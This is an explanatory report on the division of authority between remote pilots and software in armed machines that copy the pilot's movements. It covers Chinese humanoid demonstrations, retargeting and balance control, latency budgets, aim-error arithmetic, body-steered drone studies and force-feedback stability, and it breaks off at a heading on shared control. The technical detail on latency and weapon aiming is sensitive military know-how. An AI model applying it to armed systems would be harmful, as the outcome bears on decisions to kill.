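# How much authority a remote pilot should keep over a military machine that copies the pilot's movements

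## How a machine copies its pilot and which decisions must be divided

Teleoperation is the control of a machine from a distance. Engineers have long used it to work where people cannot safely go, such as the sea floor, other planets and the area around an unexploded bomb. Armed forces have flown armed drones this way since the early 2000s. The person in control is called the pilot, whether the machine flies, rolls or walks. Pilots have mostly used sticks, pedals and keyboards, but they control some newer machines, called mirrored machines in this report, by moving their bodies. Sensors track the pilot's arms, legs, torso or head, and the machine reproduces the movement either directly, as when a robot raises its left arm because the pilot has raised hers, or through a fixed translation, as when a drone turns because the pilot leans.

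Software partly controls every machine that copies its pilot's movements. It keeps the machine upright or in the air, and may also steer it or aim a weapon. Authority is the power to have one's command take effect when the pilot's command and the software's command differ, as they sometimes do. How much authority the pilot should keep is partly an engineering question, but if the machine is armed, it is also a question of who decides to kill.

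### What China has shown

The Chinese army presented a motion-controlled robot to foreign visitors in November 2025, during the annual cadets' week at its engineering university in Nanjing. A soldier wearing a light motion-sensing device went through attack moves, and the robot reproduced them in real time. Bela's *PLA unveils motion-controlled fight robot to 13 foreign militaries* takes this account from the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, which credited artificial intelligence with the precision of the match and is so far the only source for that precision. BGR's *China Revealed A Motion Controlled Military Robot For Remote Combat* reports that the army released no footage of the robot in combat. It also reports that a Moroccan cadet who tried a robot at the event thought it had room for improvement, but the cadet may have meant one of the bomb-disposal or mine-clearing machines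 also shown there.

Norinco, a state-owned Chinese arms maker, followed in August 2026 with Fuxi, a full-size humanoid robot, and a teleoperation system called "external avatar". Just before the robot's first showing in Beijing, Global Times' *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026) reported the company's claim that Fuxi could accurately reproduce an operator's movements in real time. Norinco also said that the robot could stand sentry, patrol and scout in all weathers, and that the control system was for humanoids weighing around 90 kilograms. The company gave no figure for how closely or quickly the robot follows its operator.

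In early December 2026, the military channel of the state broadcaster CCTV aired film of an armour-clad humanoid at an ordnance testing ground. A reporter put on a wearable control device, and the robot beside her extended its left arm, lowered both hands, squatted, stood up and walked forward as she did. Global Times reported her saying that its movements matched her own almost exactly. In other scenes the robot crawled, placed a demolition charge (a dummy, according to Reuters' *China unveils humanoid military robot ahead of Zhuhai air show*) and waved a group of four-legged "robot wolves" forward. Neither outlet reported whether a person was steering the robot in those scenes. Global Times did not identify the robot as Fuxi, although a Norinco spokesperson, Wang Xiaosen, listed autonomous navigation and patrol among its abilities. Song Zhongping, a military commentator, told the newspaper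 that, judging from the video, the robot still needs human control to avoid obstacles.

The film of the mirroring shows a few simple postures, with the pilot standing next to the machine, where she could see it with her own eyes. The scene does not test control over a long radio link, through a camera, or under fire.

In September 2026 Baptista reported that Reuters had reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, academic studies, patents and company documents and found no evidence that China had deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit. Reuters described the robots as energy-hungry and unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. A review of open records cannot exclude a secret deployment, and in December Reuters still called it unclear whether operational units had such robots. The Chinese army is clearly interested in them. It issued a tender for a humanoid in May 2025,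 and in June 2026 it budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect camera, radar and motion data for training humanoids. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology modelled troops and six robots assaulting an occupied building with equipment that the researchers expected within five to ten years. They did not specify the robots' weapons or rules of engagement. The United States Army has launched its own competition for militarised humanoids.

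Armed machines that copy their pilots' movements are known mainly from staged events. The evidence on killing by remote control comes from drones that crews fly with sticks, and the evidence on copying movements comes from unarmed laboratory robots. Applying either kind of evidence to an armed machine that copies its pilot requires an argument for why it is relevant.

### The control loop

Norinco has not published how its system works, but university laboratories have described theirs, and the parts are likely to be similar because the systems address the same problem. *CLOT* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes one in enough detail to follow a single movement from the pilot to the robot and back. The robot is the Adam Pro, a full-size humanoid with 31 independently moving joints, not counting the hands.

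The loop begins with body tracking. Cameras around the room record markers on the pilot's body 120 times a second, and gloves record finger movements 60 times a second. Other systems use a virtual-reality headset or an ordinary video camera, which are cheaper and easier to carry but capture less of the body.

The tracked pose then goes through retargeting, the translation of human joint movements into movements that the machine's different body can make. A robot's forearm may be shorter than the pilot's, its shoulder may turn about different axes, and its motors have limits that muscles do not share. Zhu and colleagues' software looks for the set of joint velocities v that makes the following sum as small as possible:

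Σᵢ wᵢ‖Jᵢv − eᵢ‖² + λ‖v‖²

Each eᵢ is the gap between a point on the robot, such as a hand, and the matching point on the pilot. Jᵢv is the movement of the robot's point that the joint velocities v would produce, and wᵢ is the importance the designers gave to closing that gap. The last term discourages violent joint movement. Because the two bodies differ, usually no v can close every gap at once, so the weights determine which part of the pilot's pose the robot gives up. An engineer who weights the hands heavily and the elbows lightly has decided, long before any pilot puts on the suit, that the robot will match the hands more closely than the elbows. A final step keeps joint speeds and positions within safe limits.

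Retargeting takes time, and the calculation can become unstable. *HuMiT* (2026) and *Beyond Retargeting* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describe systems that use it only to prepare training data. In live use, a neural network converts the pilot's pose (in HuMiT, after simple scaling) into joint commands for the robot. Because the translation now happens inside the trained network, nobody can read off the weights one by one.

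The pilot's movements then travel over a radio link, and the software must handle any gaps in the signal. *OmniClone* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) stores a short queue of poses to smooth the flow and keeps the last pose it received when the signal drops out. For a fraction of a second, the robot then follows a command that the pilot may already have abandoned.

On the robot's side, a balance controller takes over. In Zhu and colleagues' system, this is a neural network that runs 50 times a second. It compares the requested pose with the robot's joint angles, how fast its body is rotating and which way gravity pulls, then sends out a target angle for each joint. A simpler controller drives the motors 400 times a second, pushing each joint harder the further it is from its target and damping it as it moves. No pilot could take over this work, because a person needs roughly a fifth of a second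 to react to something seen, and the balance controller issues ten instructions in that time.

Finally, a camera on the robot's head streams video to the pilot's headset. In *Teleopit* (2026), the pilot's head also turns the camera, so the pilot can look around while their body and hands still control the rest of the robot. The video lets the pilot correct errors, for example by reaching further when the robot's hand stops short of a door handle. All these stages add to latency, the time between the pilot's movement and the machine's response. Xu and colleagues measured a median latency of 147.5 milliseconds on a real robot.

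### Why the copy is never exact

Li and colleagues tested how closely a simulated humanoid robot followed 360 short movements not used in its training, from handling objects to running and jumping. They recorded the average distance between where each joint was and where it should have been. This error ranged from 20.4 millimetres, for handling objects at medium height while standing, to 63.5 millimetres, for fast walking. Two earlier systems they tested on the same movements had average errors of between 54.7 and 210.5 millimetres, depending on the movement.

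These figures somewhat overstate how closely the robot copies the pilot. They compare the robot with the retargeted pose, so they leave out whatever retargeting changed. They also come from simulation, where the network never drops out. The team examined the earlier stages separately and found that differences between tracking equipment and between people's bodies could displace the tracked positions by up to about 20 centimetres, which added about 20 millimetres to the average joint error in simulation. Rescaling each pilot's movements to the robot's proportions removed much of this error. Six people between 1.47 and 1.94 metres tall, most of them beginners, then walked a real robot to a table and had it pick up and place an object. All the beginners succeeded within five to seven practice attempts. A robot can evidently be a few centimetres off and still be useful, because the pilot watches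 and corrects it.

Some of the error is deliberate, because it keeps the robot from falling. A motionless standing body stays up only while its centre of mass is above the area its feet cover. Suppose a robot's centre of mass is 90 centimetres above its ankles and its toes reach 15 centimetres in front of them. If it leans forward ten degrees from the ankles with its body straight, its centre of mass moves almost 16 centimetres forward and it topples. The pilot may lean just as far without falling, because of longer feet, a lighter upper body, or the way people push their hips back without thinking about it. A robot that copied only the angle of the pilot's torso could therefore fall while the pilot stood comfortably.

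Designers deal with this during training. Zhu and colleagues recorded about 20 hours of human movement for their robot to learn from, excluding tiptoeing and excessive shifts of the centre of mass. In simulated practice, the controller gained points for matching the requested pose and lost them for stumbling, slipping, colliding or exceeding a joint's limits. The trained controller therefore copies the pilot less closely when that helps keep the robot upright. When the researchers kicked the real robot hard from behind mid-task, it recovered its balance and went back to following the pilot. The pilot had not been kicked and made no recovery movements for the robot to copy, so the software briefly had authority over the robot's body. Most people would probably want it to have that authority.

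The software may also fill in movements that the sensors missed. Xu and colleagues built their controller around a set of movement patterns learned from clean recordings. When the tracking is noisy, or some body parts are out of view, the software picks the learned pattern that best fits the available data and uses it to complete the rest of the body, so part of what the robot does is a statistical guess about the pilot. They made the software use a single pattern because an average of several possible movements may be a movement no body can make. With up to about ten centimetres of typical random error added to each tracked point, the simulated robot got through 95.9 per cent of test movements without its pelvis height going wrong by more than 25 centimetres.

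Errors can also build up gradually. Most systems copy the pilot's posture without checking where the robot stands in the room, so small differences in each step accumulate until pilot and robot are in different places relative to their surroundings. Zhu and colleagues prevented this drift over a 30-minute session by tracking the robot with the same cameras that tracked the pilot. Even so, the robot failed 6 of 30 attempts to move objects from a table to a shelf. A military machine would probably drift more than the laboratory one, because a battlefield has no ring of calibrated cameras and the researchers list lighter ways of locating the robot as future work.

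### Machines without matching limbs

A drone with four rotors can be a mirrored machine even though it has no waist or arms, but someone has to decide how the pilot's movements translate into flight. A sensor on the pilot's back might measure how far the torso leans, and the software might turn each degree of forward lean into 0.3 metres per second of forward speed, so that a lean of ten degrees sets a speed of three metres per second. Leaning to one side would turn the drone. The drone's flight controller then works out how fast each rotor must spin to tilt the craft and hold that speed against the wind. Pilots in experiments have flown drones by leaning, and tilting a hand can control the drone in the same way.

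Millimetres of joint error matter for a humanoid, but the drone has no joints to compare with the pilot's. The pilot needs movements to translate into flight in a way that feels natural and stays consistent. The pilot and the software divide the work much as they do with the humanoid. The pilot chooses a direction and a speed, and the software makes the many small corrections that keep the drone in the air.

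Weapons that follow a person's body are older than either kind of machine. The American AH-64 Apache attack helicopter, in service since the 1980s, has a 30-millimetre gun in a turret under its forward fuselage. Sensors in the cockpit measure where a crew member's helmet is pointing, and the turret turns the gun to match, as far as its mechanical stops allow. The gun fires only when a crew member pulls a trigger, which shows that a weapon can copy a person's aim and still require a separate decision to shoot. The crew sit in the aircraft, close to the gun and with their own view of the ground, so we can learn little from their experience about radio delay or lost links.

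### Three decisions

That separation is useful throughout this subject because "control" of an armed machine covers three decisions that different people or machines can make. The first is movement, which includes where the machine goes and how it holds its body. The second is the choice of target, the person or object to attack. The third is the release of the weapon, such as firing a gun, dropping a bomb or committing an exploding drone to its final dive.

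For each decision, a person can be in the loop, meaning the machine needs the person to act before it proceeds, or on the loop, meaning it proceeds unless the person stops it. The phrases are often applied to a weapon as a whole, which obscures how the person's role differs between decisions. The pilot of a mirrored humanoid may be in the loop for every shot but neither in nor on the loop for balance. Baptista's report describes a July 2025 article in the Chinese army's newspaper that discussed how robots might be authorized to fire on a living target that a human had verified. In that arrangement, choosing the target requires a person, but releasing the weapon may not. Legal definitions of an autonomous weapon generally concern target selection and weapon release, and don't cover who controls the machine's balance.

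Mirroring makes the three decisions harder to keep apart than they are on a drone with a joystick and a firing button. If a humanoid holds a rifle, moving its arms also aims the rifle. If the rear of a half-metre barrel is in the right place but the muzzle is two centimetres off, the line of fire is off by a little over two degrees, and the shot misses by about two metres at a range of 50 metres. Two centimetres is about the smallest average joint error that Li and colleagues recorded. The pilot can correct the aim through the camera if there is time and the picture is steady. If not, a designer will be tempted to let software infer what the pilot is aiming at and hold the sight on it, which would mean that the software partly chooses the target.

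The same problem is more serious for the trigger. If the robot's finger copies the pilot's finger, a tracking fault could fire the weapon. Software that filled in a hidden finger's position from learned patterns, as Xu and colleagues' controller does for hidden parts of the body, could fire it even when working correctly. A separate switch that the software cannot operate would prevent this. The machine would then copy its pilot less completely, but that seems a minor drawback.

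When pilot and machine differ, an override lets the pilot replace or stop what the machine is doing, while a machine veto is a limit that blocks or alters the pilot's command. The joint limits and balance corrections in the laboratory robots are already modest vetoes. The dispute is over how much further vetoes should go, and in which direction.

There are four main positions. Some people want the pilot to have full control, with software only keeping the machine stable. Others favour shared control, in which the pilot and software both shape the machine's behaviour during a task, sometimes by blending their commands in set proportions, but the pilot can always override the software. A third group would let the machine finish an attack the pilot has chosen, using terminal guidance, which is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target the pilot has marked. A fourth would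 let the machine veto some of the pilot's commands, including commands to fire. The table shows each position in its simplest form, but real proposals often combine them.

| Position | Movement | Choice of target | Release of the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control by the pilot | Pilot; software only keeps the machine stable | Pilot | Pilot |
| Shared control with override | Pilot and software together; pilot prevails | Pilot | Pilot |
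| Machine finishes the attack | Pilot until the target is marked, then software | Pilot | Pilot starts the attack; software completes it |
| Machine may refuse | Pilot, within limits that software enforces | Pilot, unless the machine blocks the choice | Pilot, unless the machine blocks the command |

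## The case for full control by the pilot

Of the four positions, full control gives the software the least to do. Most of the people whose arguments support it were writing about autonomous weapons, years before anyone displayed an armed humanoid that copies a pilot's movements.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in a 2017 paper for the British think tank Chatham House that machines do well at practised skills, such as holding an aircraft level, and at tasks with clear rules. She said they do badly in uncertain situations that the rules don't cover, where a person has to rely on knowledge and experience. A pilot who finds a school bus parked at what the map shows as an ammunition store can work out what to do, even though nobody planned for that situation.

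Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, argued in 2012 that people read each other's intentions in ways software cannot. Its example was a frightened mother who runs after her two children near a soldier, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns. A soldier could understand her fear, while an autonomous weapon might register only a person running towards it and two others with guns. In 2015, the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to surrender. Soldiers give up in many ways, and recognising a real surrender depends on understanding what the person means by a gesture.

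Drone crews have accepted surrenders. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier alone in a trench signalled with his hands to a Ukrainian drone that was attacking him. The crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he followed it into captivity. The crew was flying with sticks, but the case also applies to machines that copy the pilot's movements, because the decision depended on a clear picture and enough time to think about it.

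Sparrow argued in 2007 that if a weapon chooses its own targets, nobody can fairly be held responsible when it kills unlawfully. That difficulty largely disappears when a pilot has aimed and fired, because there is little doubt about who chose to kill, though the pilot may still kill wrongly.

None of these writers demanded that a person steer the weapon by hand, and Cummings counted steering among the skills that machines perform well. The International Committee of the Red Cross does not demand it either. In 2021 it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate. Those recommendations concern weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention, so states could follow them and still let software fly or balance a machine.

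The arguments about judgement therefore support the pilot's authority over the target and the trigger, but they don't by themselves extend it to movement. The further reason to extend it is that a humanoid which copies its pilot aims its rifle with its arms, so software that alters the arms' movements also alters the aim. Anyone who wants it to be clear who aimed has a reason to want the pilot's movements passed on unaltered.

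However, a pilot who is busy steering has less attention left to notice that someone is trying to surrender. Cummings's division of labour would have the software fly so that the pilot can think. A defender of full control needs to show that steering with the body is easy enough for the pilot to think while doing it, and there is some evidence that it is.

### Learning to steer with the body

Miehlbradt, Cherpillod and colleagues (2018), in *Data-driven body–machine interface for the accurate control of drones*, began by studying how people move when they imagine being a drone. At EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, 17 people wearing virtual-reality headsets watched a simulated aircraft fly straight, bank left and right, climb and dive. They made whatever movements seemed to match, while sensors recorded their upper-body movements and muscle activity. Ten people used mainly their torsos,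 five combined torso and arms, one pointed with the arms, and one imitated powered flight.

The team then had 44 new people steer a simulated drone along a series of waypoints, half using the torso and half using the torso and arms. After nine minutes of practice, the torso group's average steering score was 84.6 per cent and the other group's was 62.6 per cent. In an earlier study, 17 people averaged 59.4 per cent on the same task with a joystick. The torso and joystick scores thus come from 39 people in two separate experiments, and some of the gap may reflect differences between the groups.

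The advantage of torso control was mostly that people learned it faster. Some participants trained for three days, and by the end the average scores no longer differed significantly between the methods. With only six or seven people in each group, the test could have missed a real difference. The torso pilots were more consistent, though. All of them finished above 77 per cent, while some joystick pilots still flew badly. Saving a day or two would be a modest gain for an army that trains its pilots for weeks, but a method almost anyone can master would let it choose from more recruits.

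Ten more people practised in the simulator and then used their torsos to fly a real four-rotor drone through six gates in a figure of eight. They cleared 87.7 per cent of the gates on average. Nobody flew that course with a joystick for comparison. Miehlbradt and colleagues caution that their courses were fairly smooth, that sharp turns might need a different way of translating body movements into drone commands, and that most of their participants were young male students.

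How a machine translates the pilot's movements into commands can matter more than whether the pilot steers with the body or a stick. Cherpillod, Mintchev and Floreano (2017), in *Embodied Flight with a Drone*, put 20 people on Birdly, a platform on which the user lies face down with arms spread and steers by tilting the hands. Another 20 used an ordinary remote controller. For half of each group, the angle of the hand or stick set the angle of the simulated aircraft, and for the other half it set how fast the aircraft rotated, as in drone racing. The Birdly users averaged 97.3 per cent when they controlled the angle but only 63.2 per cent when they controlled the rate of rotation, which was worse than the remote-controller users, who scored between 71 and 75 per cent either way.

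The scoring was also generous. A drone that passed through the centre of a waypoint earned 100 per cent, and the score fell along a bell curve to 1 per cent at 38.4 metres. On that curve, a miss of three metres still earns about 97 per cent and a miss of 15 metres earns about half marks. This scoring is suitable for judging whether a beginner can follow a route, but it gives no evidence that anyone could aim a weapon this way.

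In *FlyJacket*, Rognon, Mintchev and colleagues (2018) describe a jacket that uses the torso method. It has a motion sensor on the upper back, so it needs no cameras around the room, and gas springs hold up the wearer's outstretched arms. In a simulator, four groups of eight people flew a fixed-wing drone at 12 metres per second through 34 waypoints high in the air and 34 more among buildings. Three groups wore the jacket, one with arms spread and supported, one with arms spread and unsupported, and one with arms resting at their sides. The fourth used a remote controller. The researchers measured accuracy by how far each person typically missed the waypoints.

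The jacket groups were no more accurate on average than the remote-controller group, but people with supported arms differed less from one another, as in the torso study. Those who kept their arms at their sides flew worse than those with supported arms, although both groups steered the drone with only the torso. The researchers suggest that spread arms help people sense small rotations of the body. Rognon later said in IEEE Spectrum's *FlyJacket Lets You Control a Drone With Your Body* that most people could control the drone within a few tens of seconds. The published trial did not measure this, because everyone practised for five minutes before the test.

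The team also flew a real drone with the jacket in a single search-and-rescue demonstration. The pilot steered with the torso and marked points of interest by pressing a finger against the thumb in a sensor glove. A similar glove could serve as a separate trigger for an armed machine, because body movements are a poor way to send a command that must be unmistakable. Miehlbradt's team tested whether software could tell from the angles of the torso which of the five manoeuvres a person was imitating. The software was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

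Other laboratories have had mixed results. *The Effects of Visual and Control Latency on Piloting a Quadcopter* (Zhao, Allison and colleagues, 2018) reviews several earlier comparisons. In one, people who flew a drone by walking about, with the drone copying their position, followed targets better than people with a joystick. In another, a hand-held game controller beat five methods that used the head or body, and caused less sickness. Zhao and colleagues point out that those five methods only switched movements on and off, which may explain why they did badly. Steering with the head also means the pilot cannot look around without turning the drone.

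All these aircraft were unarmed and most were simulated. The results apply best to an armed drone that a pilot steers by leaning, and even then only to the flying. They are of little use for judging humanoids. The nearest evidence for those comes from the OmniClone trials, in which a handful of beginners learned to make a robot pick up an object within seven attempts. Pilots in the aircraft comparisons also had no second task, such as watching for someone trying to surrender, so the results do not show that steering with the body leaves more attention for judgement.

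A real flight in Cherpillod's study also counts against the idea that natural control is full control. A beginner on Birdly flew an outdoor drone around two balloons for five minutes. For safety, the software pushed the drone upwards whenever he flew it below 20 metres, which he did repeatedly. He later said he had not been aware of trying to fly towards the ground. Although the software overruled him throughout the flight, he strongly agreed that he had enjoyed it and agreed that he had felt in control of the flight path.

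### How the delay adds up

The main objection to full control is that the pilot always acts on old information. The short delays at each stage of the control loop add up, and the pilot's own response time adds to the total.

Video is often the slowest part of the link. Cherpillod and colleagues achieved a delay of 48 milliseconds between camera and goggles with a simple low-resolution system, while the commercial high-definition systems in their comparison ranged from 26 to 263. *Massive MIMO for Drone Communications* (2017) attributes about 50 of the more than 120 milliseconds of delay in drone racing to compression. In the simulated remote-driving set-up of *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), the video took about 62 milliseconds and the commands took 8 to 10.

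The pilot usually adds more delay than the video does. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, recorded 21 experienced pilots in a simulator and found an average of 220 milliseconds between their eye movements and the matching steering commands. Deciding whether a man is raising his hands or reaching for a weapon would take longer than following a course.

Cherpillod's team measured a round trip of 56.5 milliseconds for the command link over their fastest radio, or about 28 each way. They chose a sturdier radio instead because obstacles blocked the faster one's signal. With the sturdier radio, the drone's camera took about 100 milliseconds to follow the pilot's head. Subtracting the video delay leaves roughly 50 for the radio and the camera mount. The aircraft adds the last delay, because a four-rotor drone has to tilt before it can change course. Zhao and colleagues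 cite indoor measurements of about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds for a ten-degree tilt.

The table adds these figures up. They come from different machines, so the totals show only the general scale.

| Stage | Quick system (milliseconds) | Slow system (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera to display | 48 | 263 |
| Pilot's response | 220 | 220 |
| Command to the drone | 28 | 50 |
| Drone tilts by ten degrees | 200 | 400 |
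| Total | about 500 | about 930 |
| Distance covered at 20 metres per second | 10 metres | 19 metres |

At 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour, a drone covers two metres in 100 milliseconds. Suppose a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands when a drone diving at him is eight metres away. Even with the quick system, the drone reaches him before the pilot's command has finished turning it. The drone begins to tilt earlier than the table's last stage implies, so the pilot might still make it miss, but only by deciding almost instantly. The ability to recognise surrender is one of the best arguments for keeping a person in control, but it is of little use over the last ten metres or so.

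Only part of this delay comes from flying the aircraft remotely. A pilot on board would still need 220 milliseconds to respond, and the aircraft would still need time to tilt. The video and radio links add 76 milliseconds in the quick system and 313 in the slow one, or about 1.5 and 6.3 metres of flight. Onboard software has a larger speed advantage over the remote pilot because it needs neither the links nor a human response, but this advantage is useful only if the software can assess what it detects.

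### The speed of humanoids

Humanoids that copy their pilots have been slower to respond than drones, though they are improving. *ExtremControl* (2026) estimates the latency of ten earlier systems from their published videos, by timing the delay between the pilot's hand movement and the robot's. The estimates run from about 178 milliseconds to more than 700. With the same method, the researchers measured 54 milliseconds for their own system when the pilot wore wired motion-capture equipment and 64 with a wireless headset.

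They achieved this largely by changing how the motors respond. The damping in an ordinary motor controller resists the movement the pilot wants as well as any wobble, so the joint trails behind a moving target. The new controller sends the motor a share η of the target's speed along with its position, so the damping resists less of the intended movement. For smooth, slow movements, the lag is roughly

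2(1 − η)/ω

where ω is the natural frequency of the joint, a measure of how quickly it springs towards its target. With ω at 10 radians per second, the lag falls from 200 milliseconds when η is zero to 20 when η is 0.9. A larger share makes the joint overshoot between commands. With a new command every 20 milliseconds, the researchers' formula puts the limit at 0.95. The robot's trained controller can compensate for some of the lag by itself, and the saving on the whole system was about 70 milliseconds. The researchers consider 50 milliseconds to be the practical minimum on their hardware.

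In November 2026 the Chinese robot maker Unitree claimed similar speeds for a commercial system. According to UA.NEWS's *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian*, the company gave a latency of about 100 milliseconds in standard mode and 80 in dynamic mode, with "synchronisation" of 99.8 and 99.5 per cent. Its video showed robots copying punches, running and a somersault. Unitree did not disclose how it calculated the figures, so outsiders cannot tell what 99.8 per cent synchronisation means or whether the latency includes a long radio link. The speed is plausible, because *ExtremControl* reported a lower latency on a Unitree robot and explained how it was measured.

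These figures cover the time from the pilot's movement to the robot's. A distant pilot also has to wait for the video. Adding Unitree's 80 milliseconds to the drone table's delays for the quick video link and the human response gives about 350 milliseconds from an event in front of the robot to its response.

### What delay does to performance

*ExtremControl* tested how much these delays matter by holding back the pilot's movements for a set time before passing them to the robot. The pilot attempted each of three tasks ten times at every delay.

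| Latency | Ping-pong balls returned | Time a ball stayed balanced on a paddle | Time to stack cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 50 ms | 80% | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| about 100 ms | 60% | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
| about 150 ms | 30% | 1.3 s | 9.5 s |
| about 200 ms | 20% | 1.5 s | 10.1 s |

With only ten trials, the difference between 20 and 30 per cent is a single ball, but the fall from eight returns to two is harder to attribute to chance. Stacking cubes took only about a third longer at the longest delay, because a cube stays where it is while the pilot waits. Latency that ruins one task may barely affect another, so no single latency figure can settle whether a pilot should have full control. Placing a demolition charge resembles stacking cubes, while keeping a rifle on a running person is closer to ping-pong.

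Steering a ground vehicle falls in between. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people drive a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, and delayed their commands by up to 500 milliseconds. The drivers slowed down and strayed further from the route as the delay grew, and the first significant loss of both speed and accuracy came between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Electrical recordings from the scalp changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in a pattern the researchers associate with mental effort. The drivers were apparently working harder even at delays too short to make their driving measurably worse. If that holds for armed machines, a pilot could steer well with a delay of 150 milliseconds and still have less attention left for deciding whether to shoot.

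The experiment used a joystick, and delay may be more unpleasant when the machine copies the pilot's movements. A pilot whose head turns the camera feels the turn at once in the inner ear but sees it late. In the helicopter trials that Zhao and colleagues review, as the delay increased, pilots wearing headsets flew worse and felt sick more often and more severely. In Cherpillod's simulator study, two of the 42 volunteers quit because of nausea.

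### Feeling what the machine feels

So far the pilot has had only a picture to go by. Force feedback adds touch, using motors that push on the pilot's body to convey what is happening to the machine. This appeals to defenders of full control because it might let the pilot take over some of the work of the machine's balance controller.

Joao Ramos and Sangbae Kim built such a system for a small two-legged robot called Little HERMES. Connellan, in *Robot, do what I do*, explains that the force on the pilot was proportional to the difference in speed between pilot and robot, or

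F = b(v_robot − v_pilot)

where b sets the strength of the feedback. If the robot moved faster than the pilot, the system pushed the pilot along. If the robot fell behind, the pilot felt drag. The two bodies therefore tended to settle into the same rhythm, and the pilot could feel the robot struggling before it was obvious to the eye.

Ramos and Kim scaled movement between a person and a smaller robot by treating both as inverted pendulums, each a weight balanced on top of a leg. The same model shows how little time a remote pilot has to correct a fall. If the weight is 90 centimetres above the ground, the lean doubles about every fifth of a second once the pendulum starts to topple. The quick video link, the human response and the quick radio link together take about 300 milliseconds. By the time a correction arrives, the lean has grown to more than two and a half times its starting angle,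 and it grows faster still in a smaller robot.

Delay can also make the feedback unstable. Imagine the robot's arm is pressed against a wall, so its speed is zero, while the pilot's arm is still moving. The system should apply a drag that slows the pilot down. But if it calculates the force at the robot's end, it has to send the pilot's speed to the robot and send the force back. Suppose the round trip takes half a second and the pilot's arm is swinging back and forth once a second. By the time the drag arrives, the arm is moving the other way, and the force pushes it along instead of slowing it. The arm swings further, the robot receives a larger command, and a larger force comes back, so the pilot and machine can end up shaking each other.

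A simple model gives the point at which this starts. Treat the pilot's arm as a free mass m, with a drag of strength b that arrives after a round trip of T seconds. The swings grow when

bT/m > π/2

For an arm and handle of three kilograms, and a drag of 15 newtons for every metre per second, the limit on delay is about 0.31 seconds. Muscles can stiffen and absorb some of the energy, so the true limit would vary from person to person. As the delay grows, engineers must still weaken the feedback or make the controls heavier. Calculating the force at the pilot's end avoids part of the problem, but the robot's speed reading is still out of date, so the pilot feels drag at the start of every movement even when the robot is copying perfectly. Ramos and Kim listed shorter communication delay and ways to anticipate what the pilot intends among their next goals.

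### Ways to reduce the harm

Supporters of full control have three replies to the problem of delay. The first is to shorten the link. For years, the United States Air Force had crews near the runway take off and land its Predator and Reaper drones over a direct radio link, while distant crews flew the rest of the mission by satellite. A signal takes about 0.24 seconds to reach a satellite in geostationary orbit and return to the ground. Video and commands each have to make that trip, which adds almost half a second of delay. A machine moving at 20 metres per second travels nearly ten metres in that time. Better electronics cannot shorten the trip.

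Moving the pilot closer avoids the satellite but gives up some of the safety that justified using a remote machine. Skipping video compression saves time but uses more radio capacity. *Massive MIMO for Drone Communications* calculates that 25 racing drones sending uncompressed video of moderate quality would need 1.84 gigabits per second, or about 74 megabits each. A racecourse might provide that with special antennas, but a unit trying not to reveal its position through radio signals probably could not. Even with a perfect link, the pilot would still need 220 milliseconds to respond, and jamming can cut any radio link.

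A predictive display leaves the delay in place and shows the pilot where the machine probably is now. The software calculates the missing movement from the machine's last reported position and the commands the pilot has sent since, then draws the machine or shifts the whole picture to match. The pilot steers the predicted machine, and the real one follows. This works well for a drone in open air, because the drone's own movement follows from physics and from commands that the software already has.

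A predictive display works much less well for other people than for the machine itself. It can show a drone ten metres further on, but it still shows a soldier as he stood half a second ago. If he has since raised his hands, the available data would not show it. Software could guess how he will move, but the pilot would then be using a guess, presented as a picture, to decide whether to kill him.

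Predicting the pilot's movements has a similar drawback. *ExtremControl* reports that lag fell to about 20 milliseconds, whatever the motor settings, when the controller received the next 0.64 seconds of a recorded movement in advance. In live control that recording doesn't exist, because the pilot has not moved yet. Software can estimate the next movement from the last few, and the estimate may be good for a steady walk. But when the pilot stops suddenly, the robot briefly continues with a movement the pilot never made. If that movement were a trigger pull, the robot could fire when the pilot had not, which would defeat the purpose of full control.

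The remaining way to deal with delay is to slow down. Chen's drivers did this without being told, and at five metres per second a vehicle travels only two and a half metres during a half-second delay. Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell found in the 1960s that people working a remote arm with a long delay made a small movement, waited to see the result, and then made the next one. This method is accurate as long as the surroundings stay still. It suits bomb disposal and much of the scouting and carrying that Norinco advertises for its humanoid.

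Slowing down has limits even in calm conditions. Chen's drivers did not slow down significantly further once the delay reached about 400 milliseconds, which the researchers suggest as the longest acceptable delay. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air, and a humanoid that has begun to fall cannot slow its fall to give the pilot time to react. In combat, a machine that pauses after each movement is easy to hit, and the person it is aiming at may have moved, fired or surrendered before the next picture arrives.

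## The case for sharing control while the pilot can override

A pilot who slows down to cope with delay gives up speed the machine may need in a fight. Under shared control, onboard software handles the tasks that must be done quickly. The pilot sets the goal, including where to go, what to pick up or attack, and when to stop, and can override the software. This fits the division of labour Cummings proposed.

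How well shared control works depends on how designers combine the pilot's commands with the software's. Some systems push on the pilot's hand, and the machine still copies the hand's movements. Others average the two sets of commands, or give either the pilot or the software complete control at any one time. Researchers have tested all of these methods on unarmed machines, mostly with stationary objects.

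### Guidance the pilot can feel

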